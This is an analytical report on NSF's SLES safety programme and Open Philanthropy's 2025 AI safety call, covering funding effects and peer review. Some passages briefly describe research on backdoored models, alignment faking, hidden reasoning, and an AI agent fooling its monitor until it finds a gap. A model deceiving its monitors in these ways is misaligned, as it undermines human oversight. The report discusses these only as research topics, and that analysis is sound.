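Most SLES projects are still running, so their publications are an early and incomplete measure, but the talks at the 2025 meeting show how widely the research topics varied. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke on "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". Watermarks are hidden signals that help people identify AI-generated text or images, and their weakness matters to anyone who hopes to use them against fraud or misinformation. The subject is close to the security research NSF had excluded, since a strong watermark has to survive attempts to remove it. Other investigators presented the formal language developed in the Nebraska and Augusta project and a method of adapting systems while they run.

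The Delaware vehicle project shows that titles can be a poor guide to results. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, by Peng, Shi and Yang, aimed to reduce failures in a car's learned models, its hardware and the operating system that must deliver decisions on time. Only one of the five papers they list is about driving. The others explain the decisions of vision models or detect their mistakes. They include a NeurIPS 2024 paper on getting models to make correct predictions for correct reasons and an ICML 2025 paper on explaining tumour diagnoses. The team also released a data set of more than 4,000 reasons for identifying 1,000 kinds of object in images.

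That work is closer to interpretability than the project's title implies, which is good for a donor that cares about the subject. But it is unclear how much of the work the grant caused. The Purdue and Georgia Tech awards began in October 2024. If Delaware's began at about the same time, the team had probably finished its two papers for 2024 conferences before NSF's money arrived.

### Open Philanthropy's own call

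Two years after the SLES solicitation, Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) and planned to judge the proposals itself. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months, or more if the applications were good enough. NSF had planned to spend about half that amount on SLES over two years.

The call listed 21 research areas. It starred eight as favourites and marked three with a dagger to warn applicants of a higher bar. Four of the favourites were in a group called adversarial machine learning. They included finding inputs that make a model pursue goals its developers tried to prevent, and planting hidden misbehaviour in a model to see whether standard safety methods can remove it. Two more concerned models that pretend to be aligned during training and models that hide meanings in their written reasoning. The last two were practical uses of interpretability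 and estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling.

None of the 21 areas was about vehicles, robots or power systems. Nearly all concerned large language models or the more capable systems that might follow them. Open Philanthropy's call and SLES both included interpretability and monitoring. But NSF's rule against security research excluded at least part of the biggest group of areas that Open Philanthropy favoured. The rule didn't exclude the whole group, because Open Philanthropy was especially interested in failures that arise in ordinary use, without an attacker.

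Judging a 2023 programme entirely by a 2025 list would be unfair, because language models improved a great deal in between and Open Philanthropy may have wanted different things when it discussed SLES with NSF. Open Philanthropy also said that its list favoured subjects its staff knew well and did not rank subjects by importance. Still, the 2025 call gives a good idea of what Open Philanthropy asked for when it didn't have to agree on the wording with anyone else.

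Researchers could apply to Open Philanthropy with much less work, starting with a 300-word expression of interest rather than NSF's project description of up to 15 pages. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, invite the strongest applicants to submit a full proposal, and decide within roughly two months of the application. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could fund access to commercial models, a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a whole new research organisation. An SLES award, by contrast, had to be a research project at an eligible American institution.

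The two routes funded quite different work at Ohio State. SLES paid for Ohio State researchers' part in the first-round reinforcement learning project and probably for the later one on people and AI. Huan Sun received two grants from Open Philanthropy's call, according to the university's data analytics institute (TDAI, 2025). One is to study AI agents that operate a computer and can act against a user's intentions even when nobody has tried to mislead them. The other is to study weaknesses in how current language models reason, including the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A.

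### The case for control and verification

The vehicle and robot projects were not necessarily wasted, even for a donor focused on advanced AI. Alur and colleagues argue that companies neglect safety because it is hard to profit from, which makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. Coefficient makes a similar argument about market failure. Alur and colleagues would benefit from such funding, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

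The stronger reason is that control engineers have spent decades on machines they can't fully trust. A Simplex design can work even if nobody fully understands or has perfected the high-performance controller, as long as the system detects trouble in time and has a safer controller ready. Researchers in "AI control", one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas in 2025, similarly assume that a model may be misaligned and test whether the monitoring and restrictions around it would still prevent harm.

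The analogy fails when the system can work out that someone is watching it. Unlike a faulty flight controller, a sufficiently capable AI agent might try to fool its monitor, and could behave well until it found a gap in the monitoring. Methods that assume failures are accidents may therefore make a system that plans around them seem safer than it is. Even so, good monitoring would help with the many failures that involve no deception.

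Verification is harder to apply to language models. Its appeal is the worst-case guarantee, a proof that something bad won't happen for any input within stated limits. Researchers have proved this for small networks designed to stop drones and other aircraft from colliding. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the methods scale badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is harmful. Strong mathematical bounds are difficult to achieve in practice for large language models.

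Probabilistic guarantees are easier to get and suit uncertain environments better, but they can miss the rare events that a donor worried about catastrophe cares about. They also depend on assumptions about future inputs that may be wrong. Monitoring a system while it runs avoids some of these problems, but the correct answer often isn't available at that moment to check against.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gave some support to this kind of research. It compared AI with nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of validated theories and not just trial and error, and asked for similarly principled ways to predict what AI systems will do. Formal methods researchers have relevant skills, but the call asked them to apply those skills to the internals and training of neural networks, not to cars. Whether a control project is worth funding for this purpose therefore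 depends on how much of its method would also work on a language model.

### A break-even test

A test can show how much of the programme a donor would need to value for the SLES gift to beat a $5 million direct grant. Let *r* be the share of the $20 million that went to work the donor values, and *a* the share of NSF's $15 million that NSF would not otherwise have spent on the same mix of research.

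The gift then adds 5 + 15*a* million dollars to that research, and the donor values a share *r* of it. The agency route beats the direct grant when:

*r*(5 + 15*a*) > 5

Dividing both sides by 5 gives *r*(1 + 3*a*) > 1, so *r* must exceed 1/(1 + 3*a*). The last column of the table uses the earlier illustrative overheads, 55% through NSF and 10% through direct grants, which raise the required share by a factor of 1.55 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.41.

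| Share of NSF's money that is additional (*a*) | Research money added | Valued share must exceed (*r*) | With overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | 100% | Impossible |
| 0.5 | $12.5 million | 40% | 56% |
| 1 | $20 million | 25% | 35% |

If the gift brought in no extra public money, the agency route would be worth less to the donor than a direct grant. Even if the donor valued every project, the two would be equal only before overheads.

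A donor that valued only the three generative AI projects would put *r* at about 13%, and at most 18% on the figures above. A direct grant was better for such a donor, because both figures are below the 25% needed even if all of NSF's money was additional.

A donor with broader interests might add the Wisconsin project on unfamiliar data, the Utah and Oregon State projects on machines' goals, and the Ohio State project on people and AI. At about $1 million each, they would raise *r* to roughly 32%. Before overheads, the route would then be the better option if at least 70% of NSF's money was additional. After overheads, it would be slightly worse even if all of NSF's money was additional.

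The test treats each project as either fully valuable or worthless, but most donors would give a control project some credit. Suppose a dollar spent on the other projects is worth *v* dollars spent on the three generative AI projects. The effective value of *r* is then 0.13 + 0.87*v*. If all of NSF's money was additional, *v* must be at least about 0.14 for the agency route to be the better choice, or 0.25 after overheads. If half was additional, *v* must be at least about 0.31, or 0.50 after overheads. A donor who thinks monitoring and verification methods will carry over even moderately well to advanced AI could therefore have good reason to prefer SLES.

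The test also assumes that the philanthropy would have spent its whole $5 million on research it valued and that projects on both routes would be equally good. It leaves out staff time, delay, and any effect on researchers' careers or on other funders. If a third of the philanthropy's own grants would have produced nothing useful, while NSF's reviewers avoided such mistakes, the required shares would fall by a third, to about 27% and 17% before overheads.

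The hardest assumption to defend is that *a* is the same for every project. NSF runs a cyber-physical systems programme, which in 2024 funded work such as radar-based control for small robots. Some of the SLES vehicle and control teams might have found money there without Open Philanthropy's gift. In 2023, NSF had fewer obvious sources of funding for a project on the long-term safety of generative AI. If so, the gift made the least difference to control research, which received most of the awards. A single average for *a* would then overstate how much new control research the gift produced and understate its effect on the few generative AI projects.

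## How agency peer review works and what it rewards

The break-even test assumed that projects on both routes would be equally good. Whether that is true depends on how well NSF's reviewers choose projects and whether they look for the same things as the donor.

### An SLES proposal under review

By May 2023, NSF had named four program officers for the programme, from three of its computer science divisions. A professor applying that month had to attach a numbered list of everyone involved in the project, including unpaid collaborators and advisers. NSF staff used the list when choosing reviewers.

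Each outside reviewer then generally gave the proposal a summary rating and a written assessment. If a panel met, it also summarized its views. The program officer could also seek comments from a site visit. The ratings were advisory, so the officer could recommend a proposal that scored slightly worse than another.

NSF told reviewers that a proposal needed both intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). In principle, a proposal with only one should fail. Besides the four SLES sections, reviewers judged the data management plan and, where relevant, the plan for mentoring postdoctoral researchers.

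Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe" this process, in NSF's words, so they couldn't correct a panel that had misunderstood a proposal. But from the documents they saw, including the panel summaries, they could learn things that outsiders can't, such as how many language model researchers applied and why reviewers turned them down. They might also have spotted a good rejected proposal and invited its team to apply for a direct grant, if NSF's confidentiality rules allowed it.

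### Are the criteria generic?

NSF reviewers judge SLES proposals on four criteria in addition to the agency's two general ones. The complaint that NSF applies the same two criteria to a study of glaciers and a study of deceptive AI is therefore only partly fair to SLES. Under the general criteria alone, a team could score well with an elegant new algorithm and a paragraph saying that it would make AI safer. The extra criteria let reviewers mark that team down for failing to say what "safer" meant, when the claim would hold or how anyone could check it.

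In the programme description, NSF also asked for general methods that would apply to state-of-the-art learning systems, and for applicants to consider whether those methods would scale. Ideally, a proposal would also argue for lasting impact on how people design and evaluate safe systems. A reviewer who took this seriously had a reason to prefer a method for large models over a fix for one robot. However, NSF didn't list scale or lasting impact among the extra review criteria, so reviewers could easily give them little weight.

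Even with these additions, NSF didn't ask reviewers how bad a failure would be, whether a method would still work on a far more capable system, or whether somebody else would do the research anyway. Applicants had to explain why their safety properties were critical, but only for the system they were studying, so a drone team could meet this requirement as convincingly as a team working on frontier models.

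NSF's review had no fixed place for considering a project's effect on catastrophic risk. Reviewers could most naturally have considered it under broader impacts, since NSF's examples of social benefit include national security and people's well-being. But in a survey in the National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), only 53% of respondents found broader impacts clear, while 96% found intellectual merit clear. The board, which governs NSF, also found that people often see broader impacts as secondary.

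### Two invented proposals

A control engineering laboratory might propose to prove that a warehouse drone with a learned controller will stay at least a metre from people, as long as air currents remain below a stated speed. The team would check the proof with 500 flights and run robotics workshops for local schools.

A second team wants to train several language models to pursue a hidden goal whenever they infer that nobody is testing them, and then look inside them for a sign of such goals that the models share. The team can measure how often its method works on models it trained, but it can't show that the method would work on a model that acquired a hidden goal by accident.

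A reviewer might score the two proposals like this, with 5 as the best score:

| Criterion | Drone | Hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual merit | 4 | 5 |
| Broader impacts | 4 | 3 |
| Components | 5 | 4 |
| Rationale | 5 | 3 |
| Safety Plan | 5 | 2 |
| Validation | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The solicitation gave no weights for the criteria, so the average is only a rough guide. Still, the drone project would probably win because its team can state its assumptions exactly, while the other team doesn't know which conditions matter.

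A donor focused on advanced AI might instead multiply each project's chance of success by how much risk it would remove. Suppose the drone project has an 80% chance of success and would remove 1 unit of risk, while the hidden goals project has a 20% chance and would remove 10 units. Their expected values are 0.8 and 2.0, so the donor would choose the hidden goals project. With the same chances of success, the donor would still choose it as long as it would remove more than four times as much risk as the drone project.

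But peer review could change the donor's mind. If reviewers found a flaw that cut the chance of success from 20% to 5%, the expected value of the hidden goals project would fall to 0.5 units, and the drone project would be the better choice. Technical reviewers are well placed to estimate the chance of success, but they have no special knowledge of whether success is worth 10 units or 2. The donor is also largely guessing at that value.

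### Do review scores predict good research?

The best large-scale evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Li and Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH project grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. They accounted for each applicant's publications, past grants, career stage and university to check that reviewers weren't simply rewarding famous scientists.

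Funded grants with better scores still tended to have better results. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The difference was larger for the most influential papers, which suggests reviewers could recognise some potentially important work.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the same data. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of the more highly cited half, compared with an expected 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

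The two analyses are compatible because reviewers can distinguish very strong proposals from fairly weak ones but struggle to rank the good ones. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications, and NIH could then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities.

If peer review scores are poor predictors of which good proposals will do best, an agency could favour those most relevant to advanced AI, as a donor might want, without losing much scientific quality. Reviewers would still need to remove the weak proposals first.

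Neither analysis measured safety, though. A paper that makes models more powerful might attract far more citations than one that helps prevent a catastrophe. And because Li and Agha studied only funded grants, they couldn't directly test whether NIH had turned down better projects.

### How much do reviewers agree?

Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. A reliability of 1 means that reviewers of the same proposal always give it the same score, while 0 means that their scores are no more alike than scores for different proposals.

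Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers consistently turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. Two reviewers could find the same number of faults in a proposal and still disagree about whether to fund it.

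This result sounds worse than it is, because all 25 applications had already won NIH funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that reviewers will seem to agree less when they compare only strong proposals. Reviewers who can't agree on how to rank strong proposals might still easily tell them from weak ones.

Erosheva and colleagues tested this on 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had a reliability of 0.61, which they consider good. When they left out the weakest third of applications, their standard estimate of reliability fell to zero. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of them unfunded, and three reviewers together reached a reliability of only about 0.2. Including some rejected proposals therefore doesn't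 always produce good agreement.

The figures for NSF itself date from a 1991 analysis of 150 proposals, cited by Erosheva and colleagues. The reliability of a single reviewer's ratings was 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the programme or data used. Averaging the ratings of about four reviewers raised this to between 0.48 and 0.68.

Low agreement among reviewers leads to wrong choices, especially when an agency can fund very few applicants. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) estimates the share of selected proposals that were not truly among the best. The estimate is about 18% for older NSF data, in which the agency funded roughly half of all proposals and used more than four reviewers, and about 75% for a set of biology proposals with a 5% success rate, two reviewers and very low agreement. These figures are illustrations based on averages, and SLES could have done better or worse.

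More recent evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is hard to remove. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. The particular application accounted for much more, so replacing a few of these reviewers would help very little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring small improvements, which is one argument for the four SLES sections.

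Some disagreement among reviewers is also useful. An expert in formal methods and an expert in language models may notice different faults in the same proposal, and a program officer learns more from those differences than from two identical reviews.

### New ideas and long-term funding

A donor might worry more that reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for familiar ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment helps separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the reviewer, which is hard to do when officials choose reviewers to suit each proposal, as they normally do.

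In an earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), the same team reported that medical proposals ranked 4.5 percentile places lower for each standard deviation increase in novelty. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of this difference.

An outstanding proposal would still be funded after dropping 4.5 places, but one near the funding line might not be. Research on deceptive models was unfamiliar to most computer scientists in 2023, so a similar penalty might have affected proposals to SLES. But NSF asks reviewers to reward original and potentially transformative ideas, and SLES was a new programme about safety. A medical competition at one university can't show which effect was stronger in SLES.

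Project grants may also discourage risky work after the review. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while NIH grants are tied more closely to planned projects. The institute's investigators produced influential papers at a higher rate and explored more new subjects.

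The comparison relied on statistical matching, so the institute may simply have been good at spotting people who were about to do well. If the funding itself caused the difference, that would be a reason to support promising alignment researchers for many years and let them drop ideas that fail. SLES teams instead had three or four years to carry out a plan with a stated safety claim and a way to validate it. A philanthropy can offer longer, more flexible support through direct grants, but it has to be good at picking people.

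None of this research shows whether NSF's criteria were right for AI safety. Researchers have studied whether peer review is reliable, fair and predictive but have neglected the question of which criteria are appropriate, according to *Criteria for assessing grant applications* (2019), a systematic review. That question matters more to a donor than the others, because reviewers could agree perfectly on a proposal's merit and still be using the wrong criteria.

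### The case for independent review

Even so, outside reviewers can know things that a philanthropy's staff don't. A grant-maker with a background in alignment may not know that control engineers abandoned a similar method 20 years ago. Few small teams could judge the whole range of the first SLES awards well. But reviewers with more expertise don't necessarily agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found slightly more disagreement among reviewers whom funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject than among general panel members.

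NSF has formal rules to keep applicants' colleagues and collaborators from reviewing their proposals. These rules are especially useful in a small field where grant-makers and researchers often know each other. But they can also exclude the people who understand a narrow alignment topic best, because those people may have worked with the applicant.

Rejected applicants also benefit from the reviews. A team that NSF turned down in the first SLES round could have used the comments to prepare for the second deadline, though it would have had less than two months to do so if NSF took six months to decide. Researchers new to AI safety may find the comments valuable because few colleagues in their department can give such advice.

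Independent review also reduces a field's dependence on a few people's opinions. Two people can decide a typical Coefficient grant, so a mistaken belief they share could affect many applications. NSF's reviewers vary from proposal to proposal and don't work for the donor. But NSF program officers choose the reviewers, and a small group of officers can have blind spots too.

A philanthropy could get some of these benefits without an agency. It could pay outside experts to assess technical quality, send their comments to applicants and still make its own estimate of how much each project would reduce risk. In the invented example, it would use the reviewers' 20% and its own 10 units. This would take staff time, which Coefficient says it lacks, and would leave the final decision with the same few people.

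### What NSF has changed since 2025

NSF loosened its review rules after choosing the SLES projects, so a donor joining a similar programme today would get a different process. Under rules that took effect on 15 December 2025, NSF cut the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* from COSSA, which represents social science organisations. An internal NSF memo quoted by Inside Higher Ed (2025) also allows an internal review to replace one of the two, so a proposal could receive only one outside review. However, *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, describes the minimum as two external reviews.

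The effect of losing a reviewer can be estimated from the reliability of a single reviewer's score, *r*. The average of *n* reviewers' scores has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest single-reviewer figures from the 1991 NSF analysis.

| Number of reviewers | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.18 | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.37 |
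|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Going from three reviewers to two therefore lowers reliability by about 0.1, which matters most for proposals near the funding line. FASEB reports that NSF staff can still hold a panel discussion when scores vary widely. This protects proposals that reviewers disagree about, but not one that both reviewers misunderstand in the same way.

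NSF had practical reasons for the change. By February 2026 it had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, according to *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026). An NSF spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the new rules would also help clear the backlog from a government shutdown while keeping external review rigorous.

NSF no longer requires external review for conferences, workshops or symposia that cost up to $200,000, double the previous limit for conferences. A division director must still agree, and the agency's Chief Science Officer must sign off. A donor that wants to introduce academics to AI safety might find it easier to support a workshop through NSF than a research programme.

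NSF kept its merit review criteria and gave program officers more flexibility. With fewer outside opinions, the officer's judgement counts for more. Li and Agha's study offers a little support for trusting staff judgement. About 1% of the NIH grants they studied were funded despite poor scores, and these did better than their scores predicted. But these were rare exceptions at another agency, so they don't show that officers would do as well with many more decisions and fewer colleagues to help.

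Broader solicitations could affect donors more than the loss of a reviewer would. FASEB reports that one NSF directorate plans to issue fewer, broader solicitations. If the computer science directorate did the same, a donor might get a line in a general solicitation instead of a programme with its own description and four extra criteria.

The National Science Board (2026) wants program directors to have more power over the mix of projects, and COSSA reports that the board also recommended clarifying how that mix should match the agency's strategy. This could give donors another way to influence a programme. NSF and a donor could agree in their partnership plan that program directors would aim to fund a certain number of projects on frontier models, chosen from the proposals reviewers had already judged sound.

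## Whether it brings academics and legitimacy to AI safety

Program directors can only choose from the proposals they receive. A donor might therefore accept slower decisions and imperfect criteria if an NSF call brought in good researchers who would never have applied to a philanthropy. The donor might also hope that NSF's name would make AI safety a respectable subject, even among academics who never apply for the money.

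The claims about reach and legitimacy need different evidence. SLES had reach if the people it funded did safety research that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Showing that it gave the field legitimacy requires evidence that other people changed their behaviour too, such as departments hiring in the subject or agencies starting to fund it without a donor's help.

### What an NSF grant offers a professor

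An American professor has several reasons to prefer NSF's money to an unfamiliar philanthropy's. Tenure and promotion committees often treat a federal grant as a sign that independent experts respect the professor's work. The university's grants office already knows NSF's forms, budget rules and reporting system. The university can also charge its normal federal overheads, which gives it a reason to encourage applications.

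Much of the money in a computer science grant pays for people. The largest possible Foundation award, $800,000 over three years, is about $267,000 a year, or $172,000 after overheads at the illustrative 55% rate. That might support two doctoral students and part of the professor's summer salary. The students may matter more to the field than the professor does, because they are choosing a specialism for the first time and can take it to other universities or to AI companies.

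Researchers outside the US, companies and people working without an institution couldn't lead SLES proposals. These exclusions matter more in AI safety than in most fields, because many of the people who know frontier models best work at AI companies or in small independent groups. A US non-profit laboratory specialising in alignment could have applied, but all 11 first-round projects that NSF announced were at universities or their research institutes.

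### The cost of changing a scientist's direction

Grant money can change what scientists study, but large changes are expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated the cost using targeted NIH funding calls. Each call set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or children's brain tumours. NIH staff told Myers they used these calls to fill gaps in the research they funded. Thomas Insel, who directed the NIH's mental health institute, said one purpose was to open up relatively neglected fields, which is close to what a donor might want from SLES.

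In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers first looked at whether winning a grant changed a scientist's research. Winners may be better scientists or already more interested in the subject, so he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

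He then estimated how much money scientists would want in exchange for changing direction. This required a measure of how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *f*(*j*) is how common topic *j* is in the whole literature, and λ(*j*, *x*) reflects how heavily document *x* uses it. Multiplying the two weights gives a factor of 1/*f*(*j*), so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much, other things being equal. Two papers that both mention Zika are probably related, but two that both mention cells may not be.

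In Myers's model, a scientist compares the expected benefit of entering a competition with the downsides, which are greater when the call is further from the scientist's work. The benefit depends on the money available, the number of competitors and how well the scientist's work fits the call. By observing who applied to which calls, Myers could estimate how much extra money makes up for a given distance.

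A change of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in expected funding. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which Myers put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". In an example from Myers's online appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would make roughly this change by next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV rather than a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

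According to Myers, scientists would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing their research by 30%. At that price, the whole $20 million SLES budget would pay for five such changes, and Open Philanthropy's $5 million would pay for little more than one. The largest SLES award was $375,000 a year before overheads, well short of the extra $1 million a year in the earlier estimate.

Scientists often make changes of 30% even though no common NIH grant is worth $4 million. Presumably they have other reasons, such as a surprising result or an exciting new technology. A new kind of AI model might therefore redirect more computer scientists than any grant programme could afford to.

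Myers's figures may be too high for AI research. He notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas a computer scientist who moves from image classifiers to language models may need little more than access to different models. But specialised knowledge is also hard to replace, and a robotics team that has spent years on its test vehicles has good reason to keep using them.

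Scientists' decisions to apply also depended much less on money than on how close a funding call was to their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Scientists who do move may also do less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty", in which the impact of new research falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. A donor that persuades a control engineer to study deceptive language models might therefore get weaker papers than it would from someone already in the field.

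This does not favour direct grants, because a philanthropy would face the same costs if it tried to persuade the same scientists. The evidence suggests that an open call is better at finding people who already work close to a subject than at persuading people in distant fields to switch. NSF has an advantage in finding them because its calls reach professors whom a small philanthropic staff has never heard of. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

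### Where the SLES investigators came from

If Myers's results apply to computer science, SLES should mostly have attracted people whose research was already close to the call's topic. The investigators' backgrounds fit that prediction, since most came from fields such as control theory, where researchers had studied the safety of machines long before SLES.

NSF was already paying for similar work. In 2021 Mario Sznaier presented a project called *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* at a meeting of NSF's cyber-physical systems programme. According to the abstract, the project aimed to develop verifiably safe systems that could adapt to new situations. Several SLES projects have much the same aim, and the SLES programme's name differs from Sznaier's title by only one word. So at least some control engineers didn't need a donor to introduce them to the safety of learning systems.

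Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania said his SLES team took "a slightly different tack" on end-to-end safety, applying the phrase to the whole process of designing and deploying a system (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). If a robot slips on a patch of oil, for instance, the team wants to use that experience in the next design. This idea is sensible and may be better than what NSF had in mind, but it also shows how much room a professor has to fit a call to research that already interests them.

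Interviews and surveys suggest that scientists commonly adapt their research to attract funding. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, many researchers from different countries and disciplines said that scientists tailor their topics and methods to what they think will win money. A small part of the income from some large proposals pays for the research the scientists really want to do. Health researchers interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* said they watched funders' signals to see which topics were in favour, and one said, "You position yourself where the funding is."

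Researchers who take up safety topics for the money may still do useful work. The second group of interviews suggests that funders can influence which topics scientists choose, and a professor who takes up a subject for the money may come to care about it. The donor loses more when a team changes the wording of its proposal but not the research. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until the papers appear.

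It is therefore still unclear how many SLES investigators were new to safety research. NSF's announcement names the projects and universities but doesn't list the investigators' earlier papers or grants. Someone could check the 21 projects whose investigators spoke at the 2025 meeting or appear in NSF's announcement. They would look for safety papers by each lead investigator from the three years before the award, and search the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and other safety funders for earlier philanthropic grants. Investigators with neither would count as newcomers.

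A fair test of whether newcomers stay in AI safety would have to wait until at least 2028. NSF announced the first SLES awards in October 2023, so the three-year projects should end around the end of 2026 and the four-year projects about a year later. Myers found that the effects of the NIH grants lasted four to five years. If SLES is similar, many of its investigators would still be publishing on safety in 2027 even if the programme had no permanent effect on their interests.

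### Evidence that NSF's name made a difference

Most of the statements about legitimacy come from people with a stake in the programme. When he announced the first awards, Panchanathan, then NSF's director, called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI." The Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* quotes Michael Littman, who ran the NSF division responsible for much of its AI research, as saying the agency had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals". He was encouraging researchers to apply, and the article doesn't give the number of proposals or indicate whether the applicants were new to the subject.

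Matni told Mallon that it was "a privilege and an honor" to be in the first group of winners. He said people were already using improvised versions of his team's ideas "all over the place", and that the grant was a chance to turn them into a systematic method. His department published a two-part series about its SLES awards and stressed how few projects had won. This is reasonable evidence that the grants brought prestige to the winners, but weaker evidence that they brought it to AI safety, since a department would probably celebrate any competitive NSF grant.

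The annual meetings of investigators could have had a wider effect. The 2025 meeting was by invitation only, according to the ASSET Center. Alur and colleagues list 82 organisers, discussion leaders and participants. Six worked for NSF, two worked for companies (IBM Research and the software firm Galois), and the rest were affiliated with universities. None was listed as working for a frontier AI company or an independent alignment group.

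The meeting shows both the strength and the limits of NSF's reach. It brought together more than 70 academics to discuss AI safety, including well-known specialists in verification, robotics and machine learning theory. But SLES investigators had little chance there to meet the people outside universities who had worked on alignment for years. A donor could have helped by suggesting guests.

The discussions also show which version of safety had become respectable. Participants sorted their definitions into three groups: the states a system can enter (for example, a drone never hitting the ceiling), its resistance to attackers, and its effect on the people who use it. Participants mentioned catastrophic failures, but none of the groups is specifically about a capable system that pursues a goal of its own.

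Matni's project illustrates the difference. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," he told Mallon, because each loss helps the next robot succeed. Learning from losses is a good way to make search-and-rescue robots safer, but it doesn't work for a failure so severe that nobody gets to try again, which is the kind that most worries many philanthropic funders of AI safety. If NSF's name makes learning from accidents more respectable, the donor gets some of the legitimacy it wanted, but for a related subject rather than for preventing unrecoverable failures.

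### Separating the programme from the ChatGPT boom

If American academics published far more on AI safety in 2025 than in 2022, SLES would be only one possible cause, and probably a small one. Another possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, three months before NSF published the SLES solicitation. Open Philanthropy and NSF had by then been negotiating for most of a year, so they can't have started the programme in response, but the professors who applied had all seen ChatGPT. Even Mallon's article on Matni's robots begins with the release of ChatGPT and of Google's rival chatbot, Bard.

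Researchers could isolate the effect of the money by comparing the teams NSF funded with those it narrowly rejected. Suppose the funded teams went from two safety papers a year to five, while the rejected teams went from two to four. The funded teams gained three papers a year, but they would probably have gained two of those without the grant, so the grant caused only one. A study of only the funded teams would overstate SLES's effect threefold.

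NSF has the rejected proposals and their scores, and Open Philanthropy was allowed to observe the reviews. The two could have agreed on such a study before the first deadline. With about 20 funded projects, the study would detect only large effects, but even a rough answer would be better than testimony from the winners.

However, this comparison would miss any effect on legitimacy, because the rejected teams also saw NSF announce that safety mattered. If the announcement encouraged funded and rejected teams equally, the difference between them would be zero even if the programme had changed the whole field. Comparing the United States with Canada, whose researchers couldn't lead SLES proposals, would help only a little, because Canadian academics also read American announcements and the two countries' AI policies differed in other ways.

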